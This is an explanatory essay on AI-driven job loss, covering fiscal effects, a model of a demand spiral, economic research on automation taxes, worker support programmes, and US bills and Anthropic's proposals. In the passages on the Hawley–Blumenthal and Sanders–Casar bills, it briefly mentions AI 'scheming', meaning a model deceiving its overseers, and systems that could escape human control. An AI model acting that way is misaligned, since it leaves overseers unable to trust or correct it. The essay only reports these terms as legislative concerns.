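Citrini describes federal revenue as essentially "a tax on human time", because most of it comes from income and payroll taxes. Payroll taxes, which fund Social Security and part of Medicare, take 15.3% of most wages, counting the worker's and employer's shares. Losing $720 billion in wages would cost those programmes about $110 billion a year. The government would also have to pay $288 billion in benefits, so public finances would worsen by nearly $400 billion, or 1.2% of output, before any loss of income tax.

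Other taxes would recover part of this. If the whole $720 billion became taxable profit, the 21% federal corporate tax would raise about $151 billion. In practice it would raise less, because companies can deduct what they spend on AI and would pass some of the savings on to customers. Corporate tax revenue goes into the general budget, so Congress would have to vote to move any of it into Social Security. Sanders's warning about pensioners is reasonable if the tax rules stay as they are, but Congress could change them.

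Lower revenue would make the slump worse only if governments responded by cutting spending or raising taxes. The federal government can avoid this by borrowing in its own currency, but most American states have to balance their budgets, so they might dismiss teachers and other staff while private employers were doing the same. Borrowing also has limits. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that rising public debt is reducing governments' capacity to respond to shocks, and that bond yields, which set what governments pay to borrow, are near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. Having to borrow at ever higher rates could deepen the slump.

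### Unrest

In the Citrini scenario, protesters block the entrances to Anthropic's and OpenAI's offices for three weeks while Congress argues about whether payments to displaced workers are Marxism. The economic danger is that such unrest could stop governments from agreeing on help or scare companies out of investing. Either would deepen the slump, which could then cause more unrest.

Political pressure could just as easily slow the spiral as speed it up. Imas expects it to produce more social insurance, shorter working weeks or a public investment fund before the economy begins to shrink. Office workers who lose their jobs are also likely to be good at getting politicians' attention. Of the four channels, this one has the least evidence behind it.

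### A model of the spiral

Xupeng Chen, an engineering researcher at New York University, turned these fears into a mathematical model in March 2026, as a stress test and not a forecast. Its main variable is the labour share *s*, the part of national income that goes to workers, which starts at 56%. In simplified form:

change in *s* = −*R* − *βπ* + *ρ*

Here *R* is the work that AI takes over directly, which depends on how good AI is, how cheap it is and how many firms have adopted it. *ρ* is the new work that AI creates for people. The feedback is *βπ*, where *π* is the shortfall in sales as a fraction of what firms expected, and *β* (set at 0.30) is how strongly firms respond by automating more. Sales depend on *s* because Chen assumes that workers spend 85 cents of each dollar of income and owners spend 15 cents.

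That last assumption strengthens the spiral. With it, a ten-point fall in the labour share cuts consumer spending by 7% of output. If owners spent 35 cents, in line with the studies Chen cites, the cut would be 5%. Chen acknowledges this and defends the lower figure as suitable for a stress test.

The economy can go three ways. If new work appears faster than AI removes old work, the labour share holds steady or rises. If AI removes work somewhat faster, the share falls and settles at a lower level. If AI's capabilities grow faster than a threshold rate *G*, the feedback takes over and the share heads for zero unless the government intervenes. Chen gives the threshold as:

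*G* = *f* × (1 − *βc*)/(*βc*) × (1 + *ρ*/(*df*))

In this formula, *c* (0.85) is the share of income that workers spend, *f* (0.15) is how sensitive replacement is to AI's progress, and *d* (0.80) is the highest share of automatable tasks that firms ever automate. Chen's values give a threshold of about 0.45, or capability growth of roughly 45% a year. The model's three main runs use 5%, 20% and 40%, all below the threshold, yet Chen describes the 40% run as explosive. The proof also has a sign error. As written, it implies that stronger feedback makes the labour share more stable, which contradicts the argument.

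It is also unclear how to measure "capability" in the real world. By METR's time horizon, AI is improving about tenfold a year, far above the threshold, yet American unemployment is 4.0%. Another measure could put AI's rate of improvement well below the threshold. Because *π* measures sales relative to expectations, the feedback fades once firms learn to expect weak sales. It continues only if sales keep falling faster than firms predict.

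In Chen's model, if AI capability grows at 20% a year and governments don't respond, consumer spending falls by 5 to 12% over ten years. At 40% growth, it falls by 15 to 30%. Chen compares the smaller fall with the 5.0% drop in 2007–09, but that drop took about 18 months, and the same loss would be much easier to absorb over a decade. Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with randomly drawn values. In the mid-range runs, new work absorbed the displaced workers, but in about 14% of runs, demand fell short by more than 30%. Because that share depends on Chen's assumptions, it shouldn't be read as a 14% chance of a crisis.

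Chen's real-world evidence is also weak. Wages grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI between 2019 and 2023, but this was also true between 2015 and 2019, before chatbots could have caused it. The extra slowdown after 2019 could be due to chance.

In the model's 20% run, payments to households worth about 10% of output keep the labour share above 40% if they start within six months. Payments worth 3% that start more than two years late do not prevent a deep crisis. Existing benefits respond almost immediately, but Chen expects new programmes to take one to three years and retraining three to ten. A government could avoid much of that delay by designing emergency payments in advance, which would not require restricting any AI developer.

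### If AI disappoints instead

The financial danger that central banks describe in most detail is that AI will earn too little. The Bank of England calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, and their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Many of the financing deals run through separate companies that the cloud firms support with leases and guarantees, so outsiders can't easily tell who would bear the losses. The Bank warns that the commitments could be strained if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. In April, the International Monetary Fund also warned that tighter funding markets could strain AI borrowers, The New Arab reported.

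In his speech, Barr described a "bust" scenario, in which AI disappoints and the balance of risks "shifts from the labor market to the financial sector" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). When AI disappoints, the companies that built data centres default, though office workers may keep their jobs. If AI instead displaces workers, households and software companies struggle to pay their debts while AI developers prosper.

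Job loss and a bust also need different remedies. Lenders can protect themselves against a bust by demanding fuller disclosure of hidden commitments, holding more capital against loans to AI companies and limiting how much they lend to any one borrower. These measures would not help workers who lose their jobs to AI. Controls on developers might slow job loss, but they could also make a bust more likely. If a government suddenly delayed new models or limited their sale, AI companies would earn less than their lenders expected, and trillions of dollars of commitments depend on that revenue.

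## Does job loss justify restricting the technology, or only helping the workers?

Job loss can justify slowing automation a little. Most of the economic research that reaches this conclusion supports modest, temporary taxes on using AI, and very little supports controls on who may build it. Premise 3 also requires that helping the workers would not be enough, which depends mainly on whether governments would pay for the help and whether displaced workers would have other jobs to go to.

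### Why economists usually don't object

Suppose an insurer pays a claims handler $60,000 a year and finds an AI system that does the same work for $20,000. The insurer saves $40,000 and may pass some of it on to customers. The handler finds another job at $45,000 and so loses $15,000. Everyone together is $25,000 better off, so the insurer and its customers could repay the handler in full and still gain.

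The handler's loss is a pecuniary externality, because it works only through wages. Factory smoke, by contrast, dirties the neighbours' washing without making anyone else's cleaner. Economists usually think smoke justifies intervention, but that lost wages justify redistribution at most. If losses that work only through wages or prices justified regulation, so would every new shop that took customers from an old one.

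This answer relies on the handler finding other work. Let *w* be the old wage, *c* the cost of the AI system and *v* what the worker earns in the next job:

total gain = (*w* − *c*) − (*w* − *v*) = *v* − *c*

The old wage doesn't affect society's total gain, because the employer saves what the worker loses. Society gains if the AI costs less than the worker can earn elsewhere, but the employer will switch whenever the AI costs less than the old wage. If the system cost $50,000, the insurer would still save $10,000 and the handler would still lose $15,000, leaving them $5,000 worse off together. Both would prefer a pay cut to $48,000, but contracts and custom often rule that out. If the handler found no work for a year, even the $20,000 system would leave society $20,000 worse off that year, apart from any value the handler got from the free time.

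So the standard answer can fail when pay adjusts slowly or jobs are scarce. It also doesn't settle whether the outcome is fair. The insurer's shareholders could compensate the handler, but nothing requires them to.

### Workers who cannot borrow

Few lenders will lend to someone who has just lost a job, even if that person expects to recover and only needs to borrow to get through the bad years. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows that this difficulty in borrowing can make a pecuniary externality, a harm that reaches people through changes in prices or wages, inefficient as well as unfair.

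Firms automate too fast, even from the point of view of a government that doesn't care about inequality, because they ignore how badly displaced workers need money now. If everyone could borrow and lend at 4%, $10,000 today would be worth about $14,800 in ten years to all of them, and a firm that used the same rate to plan its investments would weigh the timing correctly. But a displaced worker who is behind on the rent and can't borrow might not give up $10,000 today even for $30,000 in ten years. Automation takes income from such workers early and raises output later, so a firm that plans at 4% gives their early losses too little weight.

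In the model, firms can automate one of two occupations. Workers in that occupation occasionally get a chance to switch to the other. Those who switch may spend time unemployed or retraining, and they become permanently less productive because some of their skills don't transfer. Workers can't insure themselves against automation, and few could live off the profits, since the wealthiest 10% of American households own almost all company shares.

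Beraja and Zorzi then fitted a more detailed version of their model to American wages since 1980, with unemployment benefits and income taxes included. Without a tax on automation, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level. The best policy extends this to 22 years with a tax that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in the automated occupations see a gain equivalent to a 0.80% rise in consumption. By the same measure, other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%.

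The overall gain is small, at 0.20%. An earlier draft by Beraja and Zorzi put it at 4%, so it seems to depend heavily on how they build the model. The estimates also describe a change that took decades. If AI displaced people within a few years, many more of them would run short of money at once, and the best tax could be much higher.

### Taxing a technology and slowing it down

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, recommend similar taxes for a different reason: to spread the losses more fairly, whether or not firms are making a mistake. In their model, workers in occupations affected by a new technology leave for other occupations at a slow, steady rate. They estimate that rate at 2.7% a year for routine jobs such as data entry, so about three-quarters of the workers would still be in the same kind of job after ten years. Those workers' incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and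 2000 and took until 2025 to recover. The best tax on the technology would have been 7.5 to 10% from 1985 to 1995, then gradually lower.

Lehr and Restrepo also tested whether slower improvement in the technology itself would have helped. They found no benefit, even when the government didn't tax automation.

Suppose a 5% tax raises the price of an AI system from $100 to $105. Employers buy a little less of it, and the government has $5 from each sale to give to displaced workers. Now suppose a restriction on developers makes the system worse, so that employers spend $105 to get the same work done. Employers again buy less, but nobody receives the $5. If the restriction instead raises the price to $105 by keeping competitors out, the $5 goes to the developers still allowed to sell.

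A small tax also reduces production only slightly, because it stops only uses that were barely worthwhile. Doubling the tax roughly doubles the help to workers but quadruples the loss of output, which is why the recommended rates are low. Slower progress, by contrast, raises the cost of every use, including the best ones.

*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2018) considers lasting inequality rather than a difficult transition. It assumes the government can tax incomes but can't charge different rates to a welder and a nurse who earn the same. If the government could compensate everyone who loses out exactly, the right tax on robots would be zero. Because it can't, a small tax helps by supporting the wages that robots push down. Using evidence on US industrial robots, Costinot and Werning put the right tax at 1 to 3.7% of a robot's value.

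Costinot and Werning conclude in their draft that technological progress is always welcome as long as governments can tax the new technology. The right tax may fall even as inequality grows. In *Should we tax robots?*, Dizikes (2022) reports Costinot's explanation that each extra robot affects inequality less once an economy has many of them. Werning called people who want a steep tax "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

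All these estimates come from robots, routine software or trade, and most of the workers eventually had other jobs to move to. A temporary tax eases the move to those jobs, so it would lose its purpose if AI could do them too. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) study policies that steer invention towards tools that raise the demand for workers. Such policies help most where safety nets work badly. As technology devalues labour, steering becomes more useful up to a critical point, after which it becomes less useful and the best policy shifts towards redistribution.

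Advocates of controls base their argument on huge job losses. The most extreme case poses a problem for that argument, because there is little wage income left to protect and sharing out what the machines produce matters more.

### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* makes a stronger case for intervention, because in its model automation can make the firms themselves poorer. Suppose ten firms sell to the same customers, and replacing one worker with AI saves a firm $20,000. The worker then spends less, which costs each of the ten firms $3,000 in sales. The firm that automates is still $17,000 better off, so it goes ahead. The other nine lose $27,000 between them, which leaves the group $10,000 worse off.

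If each of the ten firms replaces one worker, each saves $20,000 but loses $30,000 in sales, a net loss of $10,000. A firm that refused while the other nine went ahead would lose $27,000 in sales and save nothing. So none of the firms has a reason to stop, even though all ten can foresee the loss.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) works this out for any number of firms. Suppose automating a job saves a firm *s* but costs the *N* firms a total of *ℓ* in sales, split equally. The firm automates when *s* is greater than *ℓ*/*N*, although the group gains only when *s* is greater than *ℓ*. (The full model adds a cost of fitting AI into each job, which rises as firms automate harder ones.) More competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist would bear the whole loss, so it would automate only when *s* is greater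 than *ℓ*.

They then test the usual remedies:

- **A tax on profits** changes nothing. If the firm pays 30% of its $17,000 gain in tax, it still keeps $11,900 and still automates.
- **A universal basic income** supports spending, but it goes to people with and without jobs alike, so replacing a worker remains just as profitable.
- **Retraining and wage insurance** (payments to people whose new job pays less than the old one) reduce the lost sales and so shrink the problem. They solve it only if they replace all the lost income.
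- **A voluntary agreement** fails unless every firm joins, and each has a reason to cheat.
- **A tax on each automated job** works if it equals the harm to the other firms, which is $27,000 here. The firm would then lose $10,000 by automating and would keep the worker.

The ten-firm example is an extreme case. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with an AI system that costs 30% of the wage, workers who spend half their income on the industry's products, and a safety net or new job that replaces 30% of what they lose. Automating a $60,000 job then saves $42,000 and reduces the industry's sales by $21,000. Because the saving is larger, the firms would agree to automate the easier jobs. But they also automate harder ones, and end up automating twice as many jobs as would be best for them as a group. The tax that corrects this is about $21,000 a job, which is more than the $18,000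 the AI costs and far above the 1 to 10% that the other models recommend.

The model has an important weakness because it adds up wages and profits in dollars, which leaves out the benefit of lower prices. In its basic version, the firms produce as much as before, and the price falls until customers buy it all. Much of what the firms lose is therefore a gain for everyone else who buys from them, which makes it another pecuniary externality. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that counting in dollars understates people's real gains when AI produces more than the workers did, but the same applies to their basic case. The basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, and the problem shrinks when they spend some.

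The trap is a good explanation of why firms might keep automating when it hurts their profits, but it doesn't show that society loses as much as the firms do. If the trap were operating, we would also see profits fall in industries with mass layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that AI hasn't displaced enough workers for this to happen, and they describe the trap as a vulnerability rather than a current crisis.

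### Harm that is hard to reverse

Delay is most valuable when a mistake would be permanent. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that might turn out to be very harmful and that the economy might not be able to give up afterwards. Their list of possible harms includes mass unemployment, disinformation and cyberattacks.

In simplified form, an industry should adopt the technology if:

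gain this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if stuck

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is harmful, *λ* is the rate at which the harm would appear if it is, and *η* is the chance that the industry couldn't reverse its adoption. Suppose AI would bring an industry $10 billion this year, *μ* is 20%, *λ* is 10% a year and *η* is 50%. The chance of getting stuck with a harmful technology is then 1% a year, so the industry should wait only if getting stuck would cost more than $1 trillion. If *η* were 5%, the threshold would be $10 trillion.

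Waiting helps people learn whether AI is harmful. With these numbers, ten years without a disaster would cut the probability that it is from 20% to about 8%, and more industries could then adopt it safely. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption. If the harm grows with the technology's power, getting stuck with a harmful technology would do more damage, while a short delay gives up little of a very large future gain.

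The model fits unemployment less well than it fits some other dangers. It assumes society can learn about the harm without using the technology widely. That may be reasonable for cyberattacks, which testers can attempt in a lab, but the main way to find out how many jobs AI eliminates is to watch what employers do with it. The model's main results also assume that once the harm appears, it is at least as large as everything the technology produces.

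It is also unclear how permanent the harm from displacement would be. An employer that regrets replacing its staff can hire people again. But if firms stop hiring beginners for ten years, they won't find experienced workers to recruit later, because nobody will have trained any. Hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI has fallen, which makes this a serious possibility.

Even here, Acemoglu and Lensman recommend taxes that differ between industries, not limits on building the technology. Where such taxes aren't practical, they suggest banning use of the technology in the industries where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen.

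### Matching the remedy to the problem

A common rule in economics is that a remedy should target the problem as directly as possible, because less direct remedies have more harmful side effects. The table applies this rule to the failures described so far.

| What goes wrong | Direct remedy | Effect of restricting developers |
|---|---|---|
| Workers can't borrow while they look for a new job | Longer benefits, wage insurance | Spreads the losses over more years, but customers wait longer for cheaper services |
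| Pay doesn't adjust, so employers replace people too readily | Lower payroll taxes, wage subsidies | Prevents useful replacements as well as wasteful ones |
| Firms ignore the sales they cost one another | A tax on each automated job | Slows automation, but raises no money |
| Winners don't compensate losers | Taxes on the winners, paid to the losers | Leaves less to share |
| Society can't reverse a harmful use | Limits on that use until the risk is clearer | Buys the same time, but delays safe uses too |

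Restricting AI developers is never the most direct remedy for job loss, but it could be the best one available if the others proved impossible. A tax on AI use is the alternative most similar to restriction.

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose such a tax. AI models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and developers usually charge business customers by the token. A token tax would add a percentage to that bill. The customer's country would collect it, so developers couldn't avoid it by running their models somewhere with lower taxes. The cloud companies that run the models would check the developers' token counts. Irwin and colleagues admit that reliable checks would currently require access to the inside of the models, which developers would resist. The tax would also miss companies that run an open-weight model on their own machines.

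The bigger problem is that the token tax would raise money from AI without doing much to protect jobs. It would apply only to final consumption and exempt AI that one business buys from another. The exemption is economically sound, because taxing what businesses buy distorts how they produce. But it means the insurer in the first example would pay no token tax when it replaced the claims handler with AI.

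Ending the exemption might not change much either. A 10% tax on the insurer's $20,000 system would reduce its annual saving from $40,000 to $38,000. Such a tax would prevent replacements only where AI was barely cheaper than a person. An economist would see that as an advantage, since those replacements do the least good. But slowing mass displacement would require a far higher tax or a direct limit on the use of AI. If AI becomes as cheap as its makers hope, the tax needed to keep people in work will be higher still.

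Other taxes on automation also have problems. Irwin and colleagues also discuss a tax on computing power, but a developer that halved the computation needed for a task would halve its tax while displacing just as many people. A levy on companies that lay people off because of AI would be hard to enforce, because companies could give another reason for the layoffs. Some governments have taken smaller steps, such as South Korea's reduction of its tax credits for investment in automation and Nevada's excise tax on autonomous vehicles.

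### How well does support work?

Unemployment benefits directly address the problem that Beraja and Zorzi identify. The economists Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel used bank records to show that people's spending drops sharply when their benefits run out, even though people know the end date in advance. They estimated that paying benefits for longer would do about four times as much good as raising the weekly amount. The usual 26-week limit is therefore a serious weakness of these benefits during a hiring freeze.

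Wage insurance also has a good record, though on a small scale. A federal programme for people who lost jobs to foreign trade offered those aged 50 or older half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one, up to $10,000 over two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and just below that age. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total, and the programme paid for itself. But wage insurance helps only people who can find a job, so it would do much less in a general hiring freeze.

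The evidence on retraining is weaker. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 studies of programmes meant to help unemployed people find work. On average, the programmes had almost no effect at first and a more positive one after two or three years, and those that taught skills produced larger gains. Retraining workers displaced by AI also requires predicting which skills will still be in demand when they finish, which nobody can do reliably while models improve this quickly.

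Supporters of controls can reply that this help would be too expensive. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 to the average affected worker to do as much good as their tax on automation. For 8 million people, the supplements would cost $160 billion, or about 0.5% of one year's American output. The total could be much higher, because in their model everyone in an automated occupation is affected, including people who keep their jobs at lower pay. Even $160 billion would be far more than the United States has spent on people displaced by trade. But the country could afford it if AI were saving employers hundreds of billions of dollars a year in wages, so the obstacle is political.

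*Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, by Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, models how workers would choose to pay for such help. In the model, a majority would vote to tax capital more heavily than labour in the long run and spend the money on a partial basic income.

Another objection is that generous support discourages work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that people with a good income from benefits may be slower to retrain or move. This objection is reasonable when jobs are plentiful, but when applicants far outnumber vacancies, one person's slower search mostly leaves the job for somebody else. Lehr and Restrepo point out that support is also hard to target, because a government can't easily tell who lost a job to technology and who lost it for ordinary business reasons. Paying everyone who is out of work avoids that problem but costs more.

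The most serious reply is that governments may promise help and not deliver it. Congress let the trade programme's authority to accept new workers expire in 2022. Irwin and colleagues also worry that, in the longer term, a state that gets its revenue from AI and no longer needs its citizens' work may lose its incentive to look after them, as has happened in some oil-rich countries. They want governments to pass the tax before that happens. But Norway, whose oil taxes they draw on for their auditing scheme, has both a great deal of oil and a generous welfare state, so political institutions evidently matter at least as much as the source of revenue.

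Doubt that the legislature will reliably help workers is also a weaker argument for controls than it seems, because the same legislature would have to pass the controls and the companies would lobby against them. Controls do have one political advantage, because they need little public money and so don't depend on a new funding vote every year.

### Developer or deployer?

Employers are a more obvious target for regulation than AI developers because they decide who loses a job. They also know which jobs they have cut or left unfilled, while a developer often can't tell whether a customer is using its model to help staff or replace them. The payroll evidence on young workers suggests that one model can do both, so blocking it would stop the helpful uses too.

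Britain initially preferred this approach for AI in general. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that the government decided in 2022 to regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself" and to rely on existing regulators. After ChatGPT appeared, many people doubted that this would be enough, and the government elected in 2024 also promised rules for the most advanced developers. But those doubts were mostly about dangerous capabilities. If AI seriously disrupts jobs, Ritchie and colleagues expect regulators to have a limited but important role.

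In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, too, over-automation comes from the companies that deploy AI. It is worst in industries with many small competitors and very capable AI, not at the dominant technology companies.

Compulsory severance pay makes dismissals less profitable and gives dismissed workers money to spend, but it does nothing for young people whom employers never hired. It could even discourage hiring, since employers would have to pay to dismiss anyone they took on. Lower payroll taxes, by contrast, would reward both hiring and keeping staff, and no one would have to prove that AI was involved.

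Involving developers is also practical because the United States has only a few leading ones but millions of employers, and developers already record how much each customer uses their systems. Developers also choose what to build. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, a summary of Korinek's work with Stiglitz, contrasts autonomous vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs, with devices that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks. It suggests that governments consider the effect on jobs when they fund research, and that workers have a say in which technology their employer adopts.

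Developers should collect any tax on AI use and report how customers use their models, while rules about dismissals and hiring should apply to employers. Requiring a licence before a model is built would fit neither role, because the model's effect on jobs depends on how customers later use it.

### What income cannot replace

Even full financial compensation might leave people worse off. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's summary, work is a source of identity, meaning, status and social connections, and these matter more as a society gets richer. If that is right, a cheque for the full $15,000 would not make up for everything the claims handler lost.

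Some of this value should already affect employers' decisions, because people will accept lower pay to keep a job they love. If the handler would stay for $35,000, the insurer would still choose the $20,000 system, and on these figures that would be the right choice as long as someone compensated the handler. The case for intervention is stronger where job losses also harm other people, such as when a town loses its main employer and its young people leave.

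The value of work is also hard to separate from the shame of being without it. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they still weren't working. Unemployment therefore seems to hurt partly because people are failing to do what others expect of them, and those expectations might change if many more people were out of work.

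But they might change slowly, and someone displaced at 45 can't wait a generation. That is a good reason to slow the job losses, but it doesn't favour restricting developers over other ways of slowing them. Controls on AI models would protect jobs that people hate as well as jobs that give their lives meaning. Shorter working weeks would let more people keep a job, and subsidies could support the work people would most regret losing.

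## What have lawmakers and companies proposed?

No major proposal sets an unemployment level that would trigger restrictions on AI developers. The harshest of the four main federal bills doesn't mention jobs. The other three treat jobs as a concern but don't say how much job loss would start or end the controls. Anthropic does name unemployment levels, but the limits it supports seem to apply to employers. None of the bills had become law by December 2026, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

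### Testing before release

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would require developers to join a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over a model's code, training data and parameters on request. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A supercomputer doing a billion billion operations a second would take about three years to do that many.

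A developer that refused to take part could not legally deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The biggest developers could probably afford that minimum, which is $365 million a year, but the bill sets no maximum.

The department would test how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control over a model, the risk that an adversary turns it into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a model deceives the people in charge of it. It also covers "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Read strictly, the "and" means that all three would have to erode at once.

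Even on the broadest reading, job loss alone could not block a release, because the ban on deployment applies only to developers that stay out of the programme or withhold what the department asks for. If the tests suggested that a model would eliminate a million jobs, the department would report this to the developer, which could still release the model.

Jobs could matter more later, in the plan for permanent oversight that the energy secretary would have to send Congress within 360 days. The plan would have to make recommendations on licensing, assess whether AI threatens economic competition, "including in labor markets", and offer options for dealing with urgent cases. The department would also prepare options that include "potential nationalization", but only for preventing or managing superintelligence. Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could use these powers.

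The Energy Department is an odd choice for studying employment. It oversees the American nuclear-weapons laboratories, so it is used to testing dangerous technology in secret, but laboratory tests can't measure unemployment. The computing threshold is also a poor guide to job loss, because a model trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations could displace many call-centre workers without entering the programme.

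### A building ban with a condition about jobs

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, addresses job displacement more directly. It would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre until Congress passes laws on a list of subjects. One condition is that AI's economic gains must benefit workers, including by "putting policies in place to prevent job displacement due to artificial intelligence".

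How much this requires depends on what "prevent" means. If the policies had to stop displacement altogether, Congress would probably need to ban dismissals caused by AI and find some way to make employers keep hiring. If the policies only had to aim at prevention, a modest wage subsidy might be enough, even if it saved few jobs. Ordinary retraining would less clearly qualify, because it mostly helps people who have already lost their jobs.

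The moratorium would last until Congress passed a new law expressly ending it. A later Congress could do that whatever it had done about jobs, because one Congress can't bind the next. The condition is therefore a political demand, and no court or agency would judge whether Congress had met it. The moratorium also wouldn't depend on the unemployment rate. It would start immediately, with unemployment near 4%, and would continue even if mass displacement never came.

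Another condition in the moratorium bill could affect jobs more. Congress would have to set up federal approval of AI products before release, partly to ensure that they do not threaten "the health and well-being of working families". A regulator with that mandate could reject a product because it would put people out of work. None of the other bills comes as close to letting officials block a release over job loss. But the moratorium bill wouldn't create this regulator. A separate law would have to do that, and it could give the regulator narrower powers.

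Existing data centres would keep running, so employers could go on replacing people with the models they already use. But computing power would become more expensive as demand grew, which would slow job losses somewhat and enrich the companies that already own data centres.

The bill would also ban exports of chips and other hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. When the ban took effect, the United States and most, if not all, of the countries that buy this hardware from it would lack such laws.

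The bill's evidence on jobs consists of business leaders' forecasts and plans, and it cites no employment statistics. It quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, as saying that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, forecast that AI would eliminate half of American white-collar jobs within a decade. Such statements show that the worry isn't confined to the industry's critics, but they are weak support for a nationwide building ban.

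### Half the shares

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. Any company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would have to give the public half of its shares as a one-time tax. The tax would cover AI developers and companies that supply data centres, computing equipment and advanced robots. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI operations. A company that failed to pay would owe a $1 million penalty on top of the shares, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

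The bill's summary calls these firms "Systemically Important AI Companies", a term similar to the one regulators use for banks whose failure could set off a crisis. But a company would qualify based on its sales, without anyone having to show that its failure, or the job losses its products caused, could spread through the economy.

Seven commissioners would manage the shares. One would represent labour, and all would have a duty to promote worker welfare, along with public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. They would use the public's votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people", according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. *An End to AI Competition*, from the free-market American Action Forum, describes the commission as exercising every voting and governance right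 attached to the shares.

The commission could in principle oppose a model because it would eliminate too many jobs. With half the votes, it could block anything that needed a majority of shareholders. But shareholders rarely vote on individual products, so the commissioners would usually have to work through the company's directors.

They would also have mixed incentives, because the fund would earn more when AI sold well, including to employers that were cutting staff. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes, objects more broadly that the government couldn't stay neutral if it owned part of the AI companies it already buys from, taxes and investigates.

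The fund would compensate displaced workers only slightly because it would spread its money across all Americans. Sanders values it at $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that each year would provide $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for every American, including someone who had lost a $90,000 job. If the money went only to the 8 million displaced workers in the earlier illustration, each would receive about $44,000 a year. Usefully, the fund's payments would rise if AI companies grew richer by taking over people's work.

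Sanders points out in his summary that OpenAI and Anthropic have also proposed public wealth funds, but the companies have committed to much less than he has. Anthropic lists a fund among several ideas it isn't ready to advocate, and Brookings says OpenAI's paper doesn't endorse specific proposals. The bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

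### The harshest bill leaves jobs out

On 23 September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, released their bill to ban superintelligence. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on building or deploying such systems and a pause on other advanced AI. The pause would last until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

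The agency would monitor models while companies were building them and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would dissolve them.

Neither the summary nor the announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, mentions jobs. The announcement gives loss of control, hacking and biological weapons as the reasons for the ban. Sanders has warned about unemployment for months, so he could easily have included job loss. He and Casar evidently thought the case for prison sentences and destroying models was strong enough without it, or that it wouldn't help.

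The ban could still protect many jobs because its definition of superintelligence includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. An AI model that could do most office work would probably qualify, even if it were safe and easy to control. Some existing models might qualify too, since expert judges already rate AI's answers to many professional tasks as highly as human work.

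Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines superintelligence much more narrowly. A system would also have to work on its own for long periods and potentially be able to change itself in ways that could escape human control. If Congress adopted that definition instead, the ban would do much less to slow displacement.

The Sanders and Casar bill is also unlikely to pass. But it shows how Congress could impose strict controls on AI without anyone accepting job loss as a reason for them. Such controls might still save many workers' jobs as a side effect, and they would stay in place however low unemployment was.

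### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic organises its framework around three levels of unemployment:

- **Tier 1, about 5%.** The government would give people investment accounts, partly funded with shares in AI companies, and start wage insurance. Employers that moved staff into new roles instead of dismissing them would get tax credits.
- **Tier 2, about 10%.** Unemployment benefits would last longer automatically, without a new vote in Congress. People who had used up their benefits, or had searched for a first job without success, could get monthly payments.
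- **Tier 3, above historical peaks.** Income support would have to last for years. Possible ways of paying for it include higher taxes on capital gains and a levy on AI use, and possible ways of sharing the money include a universal basic income.

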